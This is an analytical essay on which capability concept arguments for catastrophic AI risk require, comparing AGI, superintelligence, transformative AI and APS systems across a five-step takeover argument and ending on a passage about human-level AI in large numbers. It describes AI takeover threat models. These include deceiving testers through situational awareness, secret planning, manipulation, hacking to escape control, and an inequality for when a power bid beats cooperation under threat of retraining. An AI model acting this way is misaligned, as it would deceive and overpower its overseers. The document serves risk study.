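# Which capability concept arguments for catastrophic AI risk require

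## The concepts compared and what a risk argument needs from them

Arguments that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe rely on a capability premise, the claim that an AI system, or group of systems, with certain abilities could exist. They need this premise because a program that only sorts photographs, however badly designed, doesn't threaten anyone's survival. Some writers state the premise in terms of artificial general intelligence, some in terms of superintelligence or "transformative" AI, and others in terms of a single dangerous skill, such as designing a pathogen. These are very different claims, which raises the question of what an AI must be able to do for the argument to succeed.

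The worry that machines could escape human control is older than most of these terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers published in February, says that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the possibility. It also says that experts still disagree about what combination or level of capabilities an escape would take. Some of that disagreement is about empirical questions, such as how hard it would be to defeat human countermeasures, but some probably comes from the terms themselves.

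### Five concepts

Five terms recur throughout the literature.

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks humans can do.
- Human-level AI is AI that matches humans by some stated measure.
- Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.
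- Transformative AI, a term that Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out for a philanthropic funder, is AI that brings about a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution.
- An APS system, in the terminology of Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is one with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness: it beats the best humans at some tasks that confer power, it makes and carries out plans, and it models what gaining and keeping power would lead to.

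AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence are all defined by comparison with people, but definitions differ on which people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and assesses AI with the kinds of tests psychologists give to people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, require an AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A system could meet the first definition and fall far short of the second, so "AGI could take over the world" is a much bolder claim under the first. "Human-level" is looser still. Carlsmith lists several uses, including a single system that can do whatever a given human can do, which could mean an average human or the best one, and a level of automation at which unaided machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. The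 second use describes an economy, in which no single machine has to be general.

Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. Karnofsky wanted the term to cover systems that lack many human abilities, such as one that dramatically increased surveillance by reducing the labour of interpreting data. But as Carlsmith points out in a footnote, a transformation on that scale is what a risk argument is meant to forecast, "the result, not the cause." Someone who starts from transformative AI has assumed an enormous effect and still has to explain which abilities would produce it. Karnofsky's longer definition partly does this, since two of its three branches name abilities: carrying out all the functions of human scientists in developing an epoch-making technology, or doing the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016.

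The APS concept combines three properties. One of them, advanced capability, compares the system with humans, but only on selected tasks. The other two concern how the system chooses its actions, so the five terms cannot all be ranked on one scale from weak to strong. Superintelligence is more than AGI, and Karnofsky expects that anything meeting either description would probably count as transformative. But Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not mention plans or objectives, and a superintelligence that pursued no objectives would not be an APS system. An APS system might also be very bad at many things that people do easily.

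### The argument in steps

The best-known family of arguments concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI with a propensity to act against human intentions. Stripped down, it has five steps:

1. People build AI systems with the capability in question and put them to use.
2. Some of these systems have aims their makers did not intend.
3. Those aims give the systems reason to seek power.
4. The systems prevail against whoever opposes them.
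5. The result is permanent.

Carlsmith's own version has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, and concerns what will happen by 2070. He put the probability that all six are true at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% in a May 2022 update. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey article for philosophers by Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, covers much of the same argument through four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that could be catastrophic, and why anyone would deploy them.

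Step 1 states the capability premise explicitly, and a more demanding capability concept makes that step harder to defend but step 4 easier. Carlsmith gave about 65% to APS systems becoming feasible before 2070, and he warned that his definition includes some systems that might not be very threatening, even in aggregate. If he had required superintelligence, he would have needed a lower probability for step 1 but could have used a higher one later. Two writers' estimates for "powerful AI" are therefore hard to compare without checking which concept each writer uses.

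Step 2 requires very little capability. Bales and colleagues describe a system that researchers trained on a boat-racing game, with in-game points as its reward. It learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. The system had an unintended aim, or something close to one, though nobody would call it general. Greater ability matters at this step mainly because it could hide the problem. A system that can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call situational awareness, may behave well in tests and badly in real use, so its makers would deploy it without knowing about the problem.

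Step 3 depends more on the kind of ability a system has than on the amount. The usual reasoning is that money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal. Bales and colleagues give the example of a theorem-proving system that could use money to hire research assistants or pay for more computers. This reasoning applies only to a system that has goals, chooses actions for their consequences, and has a model of the world that includes money and assistants. A chess program can play far better than any human without having such a model. The step is also disputed on grounds that no capability premise can settle. Ben Goertzel, one of the critics whom Bales and colleagues discuss, observes that safety will depend on the goals future systems actually have, and that power may or may not be useful for those goals.

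The capability requirement comes mostly from step 4, where the systems have to win. How capable they must be depends on how they win, and Bales and colleagues give three routes. An AI might be so much better than people at the relevant tasks that it outmanoeuvres them ("supercapability"). A very large population of merely capable AIs might cooperate ("supernumerosity"). Or people might hand over power because the systems are useful, as when a military gives AI control of its drones. Only the first route requires each system to be far superior to humans.

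Winning is also relative to the opposition. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express this as a gap,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t and C_control for the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to monitor, constrain and interrupt them. They concede that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the subtraction is shorthand and nobody can compute it. It is still useful shorthand. The same AI might fail against one set of defences and succeed against a weaker one, which means that any fixed capability threshold carries a hidden assumption about the defences.

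Step 5 also depends on capability, though less obviously. Carlsmith thinks power-seeking failures could reach an existential scale when ordinary accidents would not, because a power-seeking system would work against the people trying to remove it. He contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist removal. The system therefore needs enough ability to hold power as well as take it, unless humans go extinct and nobody is left to take the power back.

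### Necessary and sufficient capabilities

A burglar who can pick any lock can get into an empty house, so the skill is sufficient for getting in. It is not necessary, because somebody may have left the back door open. Being able to walk up to the house is necessary, or nearly so, but it is not sufficient.

A capability threshold in a risk argument can be necessary for danger or sufficient for it, and writers do not always make clear which they mean. Carlsmith is explicit that he is erring towards necessary conditions. He has yet to hear of a threshold that is both necessary and sufficient, and he doubts one exists. Step 4 gives some support to that doubt. If an AI can prevail by skill, by numbers or by invitation, then no single level of skill is required on all three routes, and a level low enough to be required on any of them will not guarantee success.

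If a sceptic points out that current systems cannot do some ordinary human task, this counts against the risk only if the task is necessary for causing harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of AI systems that do not qualify as AGI because they cannot fold clothes or drive cars, but that might still be a national security concern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the more general point that dangerous capabilities may precede AGI under any definition. If that is right, AGI is not a necessary condition for the risk, and its absence so far is a poor reason for comfort.

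Researchers have tested AI systems for autonomous replication, resistance to shutdown and similar abilities, and some of the results are alarming. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classes such results as evidence about component capabilities, not evidence that current systems can cause full loss of control. A component may be necessary for loss of control, but showing that a system has it leaves most of the risk argument still to be made.

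No level of capability is sufficient for catastrophe on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three factors for loss of control: the capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. A writer who calls some level of AI "sufficient for catastrophe" can be read charitably as meaning that it would be sufficient if the AI also had bad aims and a realistic chance to act on them.

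### Catastrophic and existential outcomes

The threshold also depends on how bad the outcome has to be, and definitions of "catastrophic" differ widely. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) counts a risk as catastrophic if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković put a global catastrophe at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to Baum's (2009) review of their book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set the bar at 100 million deaths or something morally comparable. Below, "catastrophe" means serious harm on a global scale, with Bostrom and Ćirković's figures as a rough guide.

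An existential catastrophe, by contrast, is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that extinction alone is too narrow a definition, since a worldwide totalitarian regime that never ended could be about as bad. Such cases are existential because they are permanent, which is hard to verify. Under one definition Greaves considers, an observer shortly after an AI-assisted dictatorship took over the world could not be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened, because the dictatorship might still fall.

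An argument that sets a lower threshold for harm needs a much weaker capability premise. California's *Labor Code section 1107*, which uses the same threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, lists conduct that includes expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Neither requires AGI. Carlsmith's argument also distinguishes levels of harm. His fourth premise requires power-seeking that does more than $1 trillion of damage, and his fifth requires that it permanently disempower roughly all of humanity. A reader who accepts the fourth but rejects the fifth accepts a risk that may well be catastrophic but is not existential.

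Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about extinction in particular. Human populations live in widely separated places and very different circumstances, and some would probably adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. An argument that AI would cause extinction therefore has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, and evidence of severe disruption does not explain this.

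Worse outcomes may not always require more capable AI, though. As Sienicki and Sienicki also note, permanent disempowerment need not begin with a disaster. People could delegate one decision after another until they had no realistic way of taking them back, without the AI systems ever having to defeat anybody.

### Three kinds of argument and a test

That last case belongs to a different argument from the five-step one. Arguments for catastrophic AI risk can concern three different kinds of risk. In misalignment, the AI acts on aims that conflict with what people intended. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. In slow societal loss of control, people and institutions come to rely on AI until they lose their influence over where society is going, even if each system does roughly what its user wants.

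Arguments for catastrophic AI risk need different capability premises. A misuse argument does not need steps 2 and 3, because a human supplies the aim and the motive, and the AI may need no planning ability. In an argument from slow loss of control, there may be no contest at step 4, because people gave the power away. That argument needs AI to be good and cheap enough that people want to give it power.

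One way to find what any of these arguments requires is to replace the concept in its capability premise with a weaker one and see which step fails. If we replace the single superintelligence in the misalignment argument with a single AGI that has the abilities of a well-educated adult, step 1 becomes easier to believe. Steps 2 and 3 still hold, provided the AGI plans and understands what power is for. Step 4 fails as it stands, because one well-educated adult has little prospect of defeating the world's governments. If we instead keep the superintelligence's skill but remove its planning, step 3 fails, because a system that does not choose actions for their consequences has no reason to seek power, however useful power might be. In a misuse argument that concludes with mass death, replacing AGI with expert-level ability in virology alone may not make any step fail. If the conclusion is extinction,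 the last step is in serious doubt, though it may have been in doubt with AGI as well.

The test is of little use for transformative AI until someone specifies which abilities would cause the transformation. If a step fails, we can conclude only that the weaker concept is not enough by itself. In the first example, a defender of the argument could restore step 4 by returning to superintelligence, by assuming a million copies of the less capable system, or by assuming a government willing to put one in charge of its army.

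## The case for superintelligence as the premise

Superintelligence is the most direct way to make step 4 hold, which requires AI systems to prevail over human opposition. If an AI greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest, nobody has to explain how it would beat them in any particular one. In an early warning from 1951, Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that we should at some stage expect them to take control (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

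### From better machines to an intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good described the best-known mechanism in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

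Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine to be built, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one soon. His famous passage mentions the danger only in the proviso that the machine be docile. Later writers focused mainly on that proviso.

Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, but his argument depends only on the ability to design machines. A machine that surpassed everyone at designing machines but was bad at law or poetry would start the same process. Good also compares the machine with a single person, however clever, while engineers work in large groups and build on each other's results. A machine slightly better than the best engineer might add little to what thousands of engineers already achieve together. So an intelligence explosion requires a machine, or enough copies of one, that adds substantially to the output of a whole field, and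 feedback from automated research strong enough to sustain the process.

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) adopts Good's mechanism and compares human-level AI to a railway station that the train may pass without slowing down. The book reports surveys in which experts estimated how soon superintelligence would follow a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents overall gave a 10% chance that it would follow within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Leading AI researchers, one group in the sample, gave only 5% and 50%. Bostrom himself expected a faster transition than the respondents did, though he warned that the samples were small and the opinions unreliable. These figures are more than a decade old and are weak evidence about today's prospects, but they show how much less probable the stronger premise can be. Someone who accepted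 the leading researchers' 50% would have to halve the probability of step 1 when changing the premise from human-level AI, in the survey's sense, to superintelligence within thirty years of it.

### From superpowers to control of the world

Bostrom explains how a very intelligent machine could become very powerful through six strategically important skills, which he calls cognitive superpowers. In *Superintelligence 8*, her guide to the chapter for an online reading group, Katja Grace lists what each skill would be useful for.

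| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Gaining support, escaping human control, getting people to act as it wants |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, or escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
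| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on a takeover |

An AI does not need all six of Bostrom's superpowers at the start. He thinks that either intelligence amplification or strategizing combined with social manipulation could yield the others, so the AI can acquire general superiority along the way. Kaj Sotala goes further, arguing that a few such abilities might be enough for a catastrophe by themselves.

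Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. First, researchers build a "seed" AI that gradually becomes useful for improving itself. Second, it starts doing more of this work than they do, which sets off an intelligence explosion and may give it any superpowers it lacked. Third, it makes a long-term plan in secret and behaves well so that nobody interferes. Fourth, it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition.

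The word "superpower" has a demanding definition here. An AI has the technology research superpower, for example, only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization. As Bostrom points out, at most one agent can therefore have a given superpower at any time. An AI with several superpowers has also more or less won already, because its superpowers are defined relative to everyone who might oppose it. It is harder to show that one system could get so far ahead of everyone else combined.

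Bostrom's argument depends on how quickly AI moves from human level to superintelligence. If the transition is fast or even moderately fast, the leading project will probably pull away before its rivals catch up. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one sufficient for complete world domination, and could use it to form a "singleton", a single well-coordinated power with no external opponents. If the transition is slow, several projects may advance together, and none may ever outdo the rest of the world combined. His argument therefore assumes that superintelligence arrives quickly and in one project, which is a considerably stronger premise than superintelligence alone. He supports the link between intelligence and control with the example of humans, whose modest advantage in general intelligence gave them control over the fate of gorillas. The computer scientist Ernest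 Davis objects that much larger gains in brain size earlier in evolution brought no such power.

### Why not "AGI" or "human-level"?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base their argument on superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In an online supplement, *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), they explain that they mostly avoid the terms "AGI" and "human-level" because people use them to mean different things. Someone who calls an AI generally intelligent might mean that it has whatever combination of abilities let humans build a civilization, or only that people have begun to argue seriously about whether it is smarter than a human. In the summer of 2025, they guessed that GPT-5 was still less general at reasoning than a human child, but they were happy to let others call it a general intelligence.

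They think superintelligence is a more important distinction, and their comparison with chess suggests why. Nobody could name the day computers reached human-level chess, but they had clearly reached it by the time one could crush the world champion. Similarly, people can dispute whether an AI system is "human-level", but a system far above every human is past that threshold wherever one puts it, so an argument that starts from such a system avoids the dispute.

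Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "superhuman" from "superintelligent" AI. Superhuman AI is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and working out what is true, though top humans may still do better at a few tasks. Superintelligent AI is so far ahead that neither individuals nor real-world groups of people can compete with it in any practically important domain. This second definition, like Bostrom's superpowers, already includes most of step 4. They argue in a separate chapter that such a system is possible, and a reader who rejects that argument need not dispute the later claims about who would win.

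They treat superintelligence as a sufficient condition for extinction, not a necessary one, and chose it because it is clear and because they expect AI to get there. The takeover story in their book begins with AIs only slightly smarter than people, and they describe superintelligence as "plausibly overkill". A sceptic who shows that superintelligence is a century away has therefore answered the clearest form of their argument, but not their view of what would be dangerous.

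### Winning without a named route

The case for superintelligence relies on predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it, as a club chess player can predict losing to a grandmaster without predicting the moves. Bostrom says we can draw conclusions about the outcome "without knowing anything about the detailed means" that a superintelligence would use, because it could probably find a better plan than any we can think of. A concrete scenario sets at best a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently it could succeed. So a critic who shows that one proposed route would fail, say because the nanotechnology in it is impossible, has ruled out one example but hasn't refuted the argument.

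The strong premise is attractive mainly because the argument then doesn't depend on any particular route, but this also makes the argument hard to test. Evidence about one route can't count for much against it, so testing it requires evidence about whether a superintelligence is possible and how quickly it could arrive. Bostrom also limits his inference to cases where the superintelligence has no intellectual peers and people have not arranged effective safety measures in advance. If several superintelligences compete, people might still lose, but it does not follow that any one of the machines will determine the outcome.

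The strong premise also affects step 3, where the AI's aims give it reason to seek power. An AI that might fail has to weigh the consequences of failing. Let p be its chance of success in a bid for power. Let W be the value of winning, measured by its own goal, F the value of trying and failing, and C the value of continuing to cooperate. The bid makes sense only if

pW + (1 − p)F > C.

Suppose an AI values success (W) at 100, failure (F) at 0 because the developers would shut it down, and cooperation (C) at 60. If its probability of success (p) is 50%, an attempt has an expected value of 50, so cooperation is the better choice. As p approaches 1, however, the threat of shutdown stops deterring the AI and the condition becomes W > C, which holds for almost any goal that extra resources would serve. Bostrom imagines an AI so sure of its invincibility that it might not bother to attack people.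 Humans would die because the AI destroyed their habitat by covering the Earth with solar panels, nuclear reactors and supercomputing facilities.

The same inequality shows that an AI can have reason to try without being certain of success. An AI whose developers are about to retrain it to have different goals may expect very little from cooperating. If C is 10, any chance of success above 10% is enough. With the superintelligence premise, a writer doesn't have to estimate C and F, but the premise gives no reason to think that weaker systems would be deterred. Bostrom's own scenario includes a long phase of secret preparation, which would be pointless if the AI were already invincible.

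### Which steps need superiority in every domain

The replacement test swaps the system that is superior in virtually all domains for one that is far superior only in the domains that decide a conflict, and ordinary or poor in the rest. Step 1 becomes easier to believe. Step 2 still holds, because even a very limited system can acquire unintended aims. Step 3 holds as long as the new system can plan and understands what power is for, which it can do without surpassing anyone in fields such as architecture or cooking.

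Step 4 seems the most likely to fail, and a scenario that Bostrom takes from Yudkowsky helps test it. An AI works out how to design proteins with chosen functions. It emails the corresponding DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesize DNA to order, then pays, blackmails or fools someone into mixing the vials that arrive. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which accepts instructions and builds better machines, until the AI has advanced nanotechnology. Bostrom asks which parts of the scenario need more than human ability and finds that only the technology does. People find gullible strangers on the internet every day, and the strategy needs only human intelligence, since a human thought of it. An AI that began without internet access might also need exceptional skill at persuasion or hacking to get out.

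This well-known superintelligence scenario therefore uses one of the six superpowers, or perhaps two, rather than superiority in virtually all domains. Whether the chemistry would work is a separate question, and Bostrom warns against fixating on the details.

Step 5, permanence, requires even less capability once the opposition is gone. Bostrom defines a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" as the abilities that a patient power, alert to existential risks and without rivals, would need to colonize a large part of the accessible universe. He thinks present-day humanity is above it and that our ancestors with stone axes may have been too. If he is right, an AI with no opponents left would need only quite modest abilities to keep what it had won. If people survived and kept resisting, it would also have to stay better than them at whatever they tried.

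The phrase "virtually all domains" serves mostly to rule out the possibility that people could move the contest to a domain where the AI is not superior. An AI that is unbeatable at hacking, for example, loses much of its advantage against an opponent who disconnects the computers and uses paper. Anyone who argues from a narrower premise has to show that people could not make such a move, or would not make it in time.

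The narrower premise can still be enough if someone supplies the supporting argument. The "supercapability" route that Bales and colleagues describe does not rely on a unified notion of general intelligence. Superiority in virtually all domains is therefore enough for step 4, given Bostrom's two conditions, but none of the five steps requires it.

### Would a superintelligence keep dangerous goals?

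Ethics is presumably one of the domains of interest, so an AI that greatly exceeded people in virtually all of them would be better than people at moral reasoning and might notice that its goals were bad. This possibility is a problem for step 2, because an unintended goal is dangerous only if the AI keeps it long enough to act on it.

Bostrom's answer is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else (an instrumental goal). On this view, a superintelligence could devote itself to counting grains of sand or maximizing the number of paperclips, though the thesis does not imply that such goals are likely.

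Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct it as follows.

- Premise 1, the singularity claim: AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
- Premise 2, the orthogonality thesis: how intelligent a system is puts no limit on the goals it may have.
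- Conclusion: humanity faces an existential risk from such an AI.

They argue that Premise 1 is about general intelligence, the kind people have but more of it, while Premise 2 is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. They think each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence". But an argument that changes the meaning of its central term between premises is invalid, as in "banks hold money, rivers have banks, so rivers hold money".

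The obvious fix is to use the same sense of "intelligence" in both premises, and Müller and Cannon test each sense in turn. If both premises concern general intelligence, they find premise 2 doubtful. People can reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones, so a general intelligence far above ours should be able to do so too. If both premises concern instrumental intelligence, premise 1 becomes the doubtful one. Programs that play Go or chess better than any human already have plenty of instrumental intelligence, and they endanger nobody because they have no information about anything outside the game.

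A standard reply is that a much more capable chess program would realize that it could win more games by acquiring computing power or getting rid of people. Müller and Cannon answer that such a program has learned to think beyond its task, which is characteristic of general intelligence. They imagine a much better Go program that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but apparently cannot think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find the line between these thoughts arbitrary. They ask why a system that can work out what is relevant to its situation would fail to see that reflecting on its goals is relevant too.

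Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. His superintelligent paperclip maximizer can think every thought on Müller and Cannon's list. To consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it needs some standard of "better", and its only standard while deciding is the number of paperclips. By that standard, changing goals is nearly always a mistake. He allows exceptions, such as when a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximizer but offers to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if it changes its goal. The maximizer would then agree for the sake of the paperclips.

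Häggström draws a less arbitrary line, between being able to consider a proposition and being able to conclude that it is true. He observes that greater intelligence makes false propositions harder to accept. To a system that cares only about Go, he says, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the claim that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal, is false. Müller and Cannon plainly meant the claim differently, perhaps as one about human suffering, but the reply also works on their reading. The system may accept that killing people causes suffering and still have no goal that gives it a reason to care.

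Häggström concedes that some of this is circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the maximizer could not recognize a worthier goal and switch to it, he answered that a system that did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximizer. This answer assumes that such stable final goals are possible, which is part of the dispute. He also says that his opponents would be right only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it but does not rule it out.

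Even a superintelligence that acted on the true morality might not spare us. If that morality required maximizing pleasure, the superintelligence could have reason to turn all available matter, including human brains, into something that produced pleasure more efficiently. Müller and Cannon grant that a superintelligence might conclude, on ethical grounds, that human extinction was best, though they think this would undermine the point of calling it a risk.

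Häggström's reply seems to answer the charge that the argument is invalid, but it is less successful at showing that a superintelligence would keep its goals. For the argument to be valid, it is enough that a system able to defeat humanity could also have goals whose pursuit would destroy us. No claim about every level of intelligence and every goal is needed. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, comes close to this narrower claim. Its capability premise is that a superintelligence would have the means to bring the Earth's resources under its control, and it does not specify whether those means amount to general intelligence in Müller and Cannon's sense.

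To defeat the repaired argument, Müller and Cannon would need to show that every such system would revise its goals, that the revision would make it safe, and that this would happen before it did irreversible harm. Their evidence that humans sometimes revise their goals falls well short of this. Bales and colleagues point out that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such self-examination. If general intelligence and dangerous goals go together in some humans, it is hard to see why they could not do so in a machine.

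Häggström has shown less about the stability of goals. His paperclip maximizer has a single fixed goal because he gave it one. A real system might have several loosely held and conflicting aims, as people do, and reflection might then change what it pursued. He credits Stuart Armstrong with suggesting that reflection might lead to an intermediate number of stable goals, fewer than orthogonality allows but more than the one that objective morality would permit. Developers would then have to find out which starting points led to good goals. This picture doesn't support a confident prediction that an AI will keep whatever goal it starts with, though the resulting goals could still be unsafe.

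None of this establishes how large the risk is, either. Häggström's argument supports only a probability above zero, and he bases his own estimate, around 10% over the next hundred years, on other work. Goertzel's point about power-seeking applies here too, since the risk depends on the goals future systems actually have, and Bales and colleagues note that human intentions and training will probably constrain these. A thesis about what is possible in principle can show that intelligence doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but it can't show that step 2 is likely.

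The dispute affects how to word the capability premise. Müller and Cannon's objection starts from the breadth of "virtually all domains", because that breadth makes the AI an expert in ethics. If the premise mentions only the abilities that win conflicts, such as strategy, persuasion and weapons research, it no longer implies that the system is good at moral reasoning or inclined to do any. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly. A writer who gives up the breadth has to explain at step 4 why people could not move the conflict to a domain where the AI is weak, a possibility the broader premise had ruled out.

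## The case for human-level AI in large numbers

At step 4, the "supernumerosity" route relies on numbers and cooperation instead of individually superior AIs. Karnofsky makes the best-known case for it in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He recaps Bostrom's cognitive superpowers and then argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity without them.

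Karnofsky uses "defeat" literally, to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He postpones steps 2 and 3 by supposing that people, for some odd reason, keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He compares these AIs to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who attack us using only the internet, which would be alarming even if none of them were geniuses.

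Karnofsky uses "human-level" in a fairly demanding sense. The AI he describes can do more or less any intellectual task a person could do remotely from a computer, and each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid scientist, software engineer or trader.

### Counting the copies

Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the developer can use the same computing power to run a great many copies. Computation is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second.

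Karnofsky adapts his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation transformative AI might need. He supposes that such AI arrives around 2036 as a single system, and the sum then has four steps:

1. Training the system takes about 10^30 FLOP.
2. Running one copy takes about 10^14 FLOP/s.
3. The training computation would therefore run one copy for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.
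4. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so 10^16 seconds is about 317 million years.

Karnofsky rounds this to 300 million years, or several hundred million copies running for about a year each. By his comparisons, that is over 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. It is about 6% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at roughly 5 billion.

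The answer is an amount of work in copy-years, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. *Counting AGIs*, a post that compares such estimates, gives 100 days as a common length for a training run. If the developer had spent 10^30 FLOP in 100 days, the same machines could run nearly 1.2 billion copies at once, provided the machines worked as efficiently as in training.

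The division is correct, but the inputs are very uncertain. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. With her figure and the same training compute, there would be about 30 million copies. He says that using all her central assumptions would give more copies than his own estimate, but at a later date. He also treats his number of copies as a starting point, because the AIs could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run more copies on the hardware they had.

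### The sum with 2025 figures

Training runs were much smaller in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released that February, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Using Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run each copy, 10^26 FLOP could run only about 32,000 copies for a year. *Counting AGIs* extends Epoch AI's projections and projects that the largest feasible training run will pass 10^30 FLOP in about 2034.

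Leading companies also have a lot of hardware for serving customers, so counting only the computation in one training run gives too low a figure. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) used the serving hardware in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, written for Epoch AI, and estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for about 10^25 FLOP a day. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives an H100's rated speed as 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. The daily figure implies that the chips achieve about 12% of their rated speed, which is within the 5% to 30% that Denain and colleagues assumed.

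They then estimated how much text this hardware could produce. Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and GPT-5 probably needs 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token. Using this range and statistics on ChatGPT use, they arrived at about 19 trillion tokens a day.

The number of workers that represents depends on how a day's work is measured. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, so at that rate an eight-hour day of work would take 800,000 to 8 million. The table compares these measures with two based on the computation needed to run a mind.

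| What one worker requires | Workers on OpenAI's 2025 serving hardware |
|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s, a common estimate for the human brain | About 100,000 |
| 10^14 FLOP/s, Karnofsky's running cost | About 1.2 million |
| 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 2.4 to 24 million |
| 240,000 tokens a day | About 80 million |

Denain and colleagues combined the two token measures to get a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Karnofsky's running cost, applied to the same hardware, gives a number inside that interval, so his 2022 guess looks reasonable.

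Two more estimates allow a rough extension of the 7 million figure to the whole world. OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power to run models, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the company's share of the world's AI computing at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. If every AI chip in the world had run models like GPT-5 and none had trained new ones, they would have supported roughly 100 to 160 million workers, or 2% to 3% of the working-age population. This estimate is at least as uncertain as the 7 million. A post on a personal blog, 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), puts the worldwide figure at only 6.8 million, based partly on what customers pay.

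These numbers are rising quickly. OpenAI's spending on computing roughly doubled to $13 billion between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports a commitment of about $50 billion for 2026. Still, the 2025 calculation doesn't give a population comparable to humanity's. It also counts only work on tasks that AI could already do, and Denain and colleagues warn that OpenAI could not have done the jobs of 7 million people. We can use the calculation to estimate how many copies would exist if the AI were human-level, but not as evidence that the AI is human-level.

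### What takes the place of superior intelligence

The argument relies on speed, copying and coordination as well as numbers, since a population of 7 million people who each go about their own lives isn't dangerous just because it is large.

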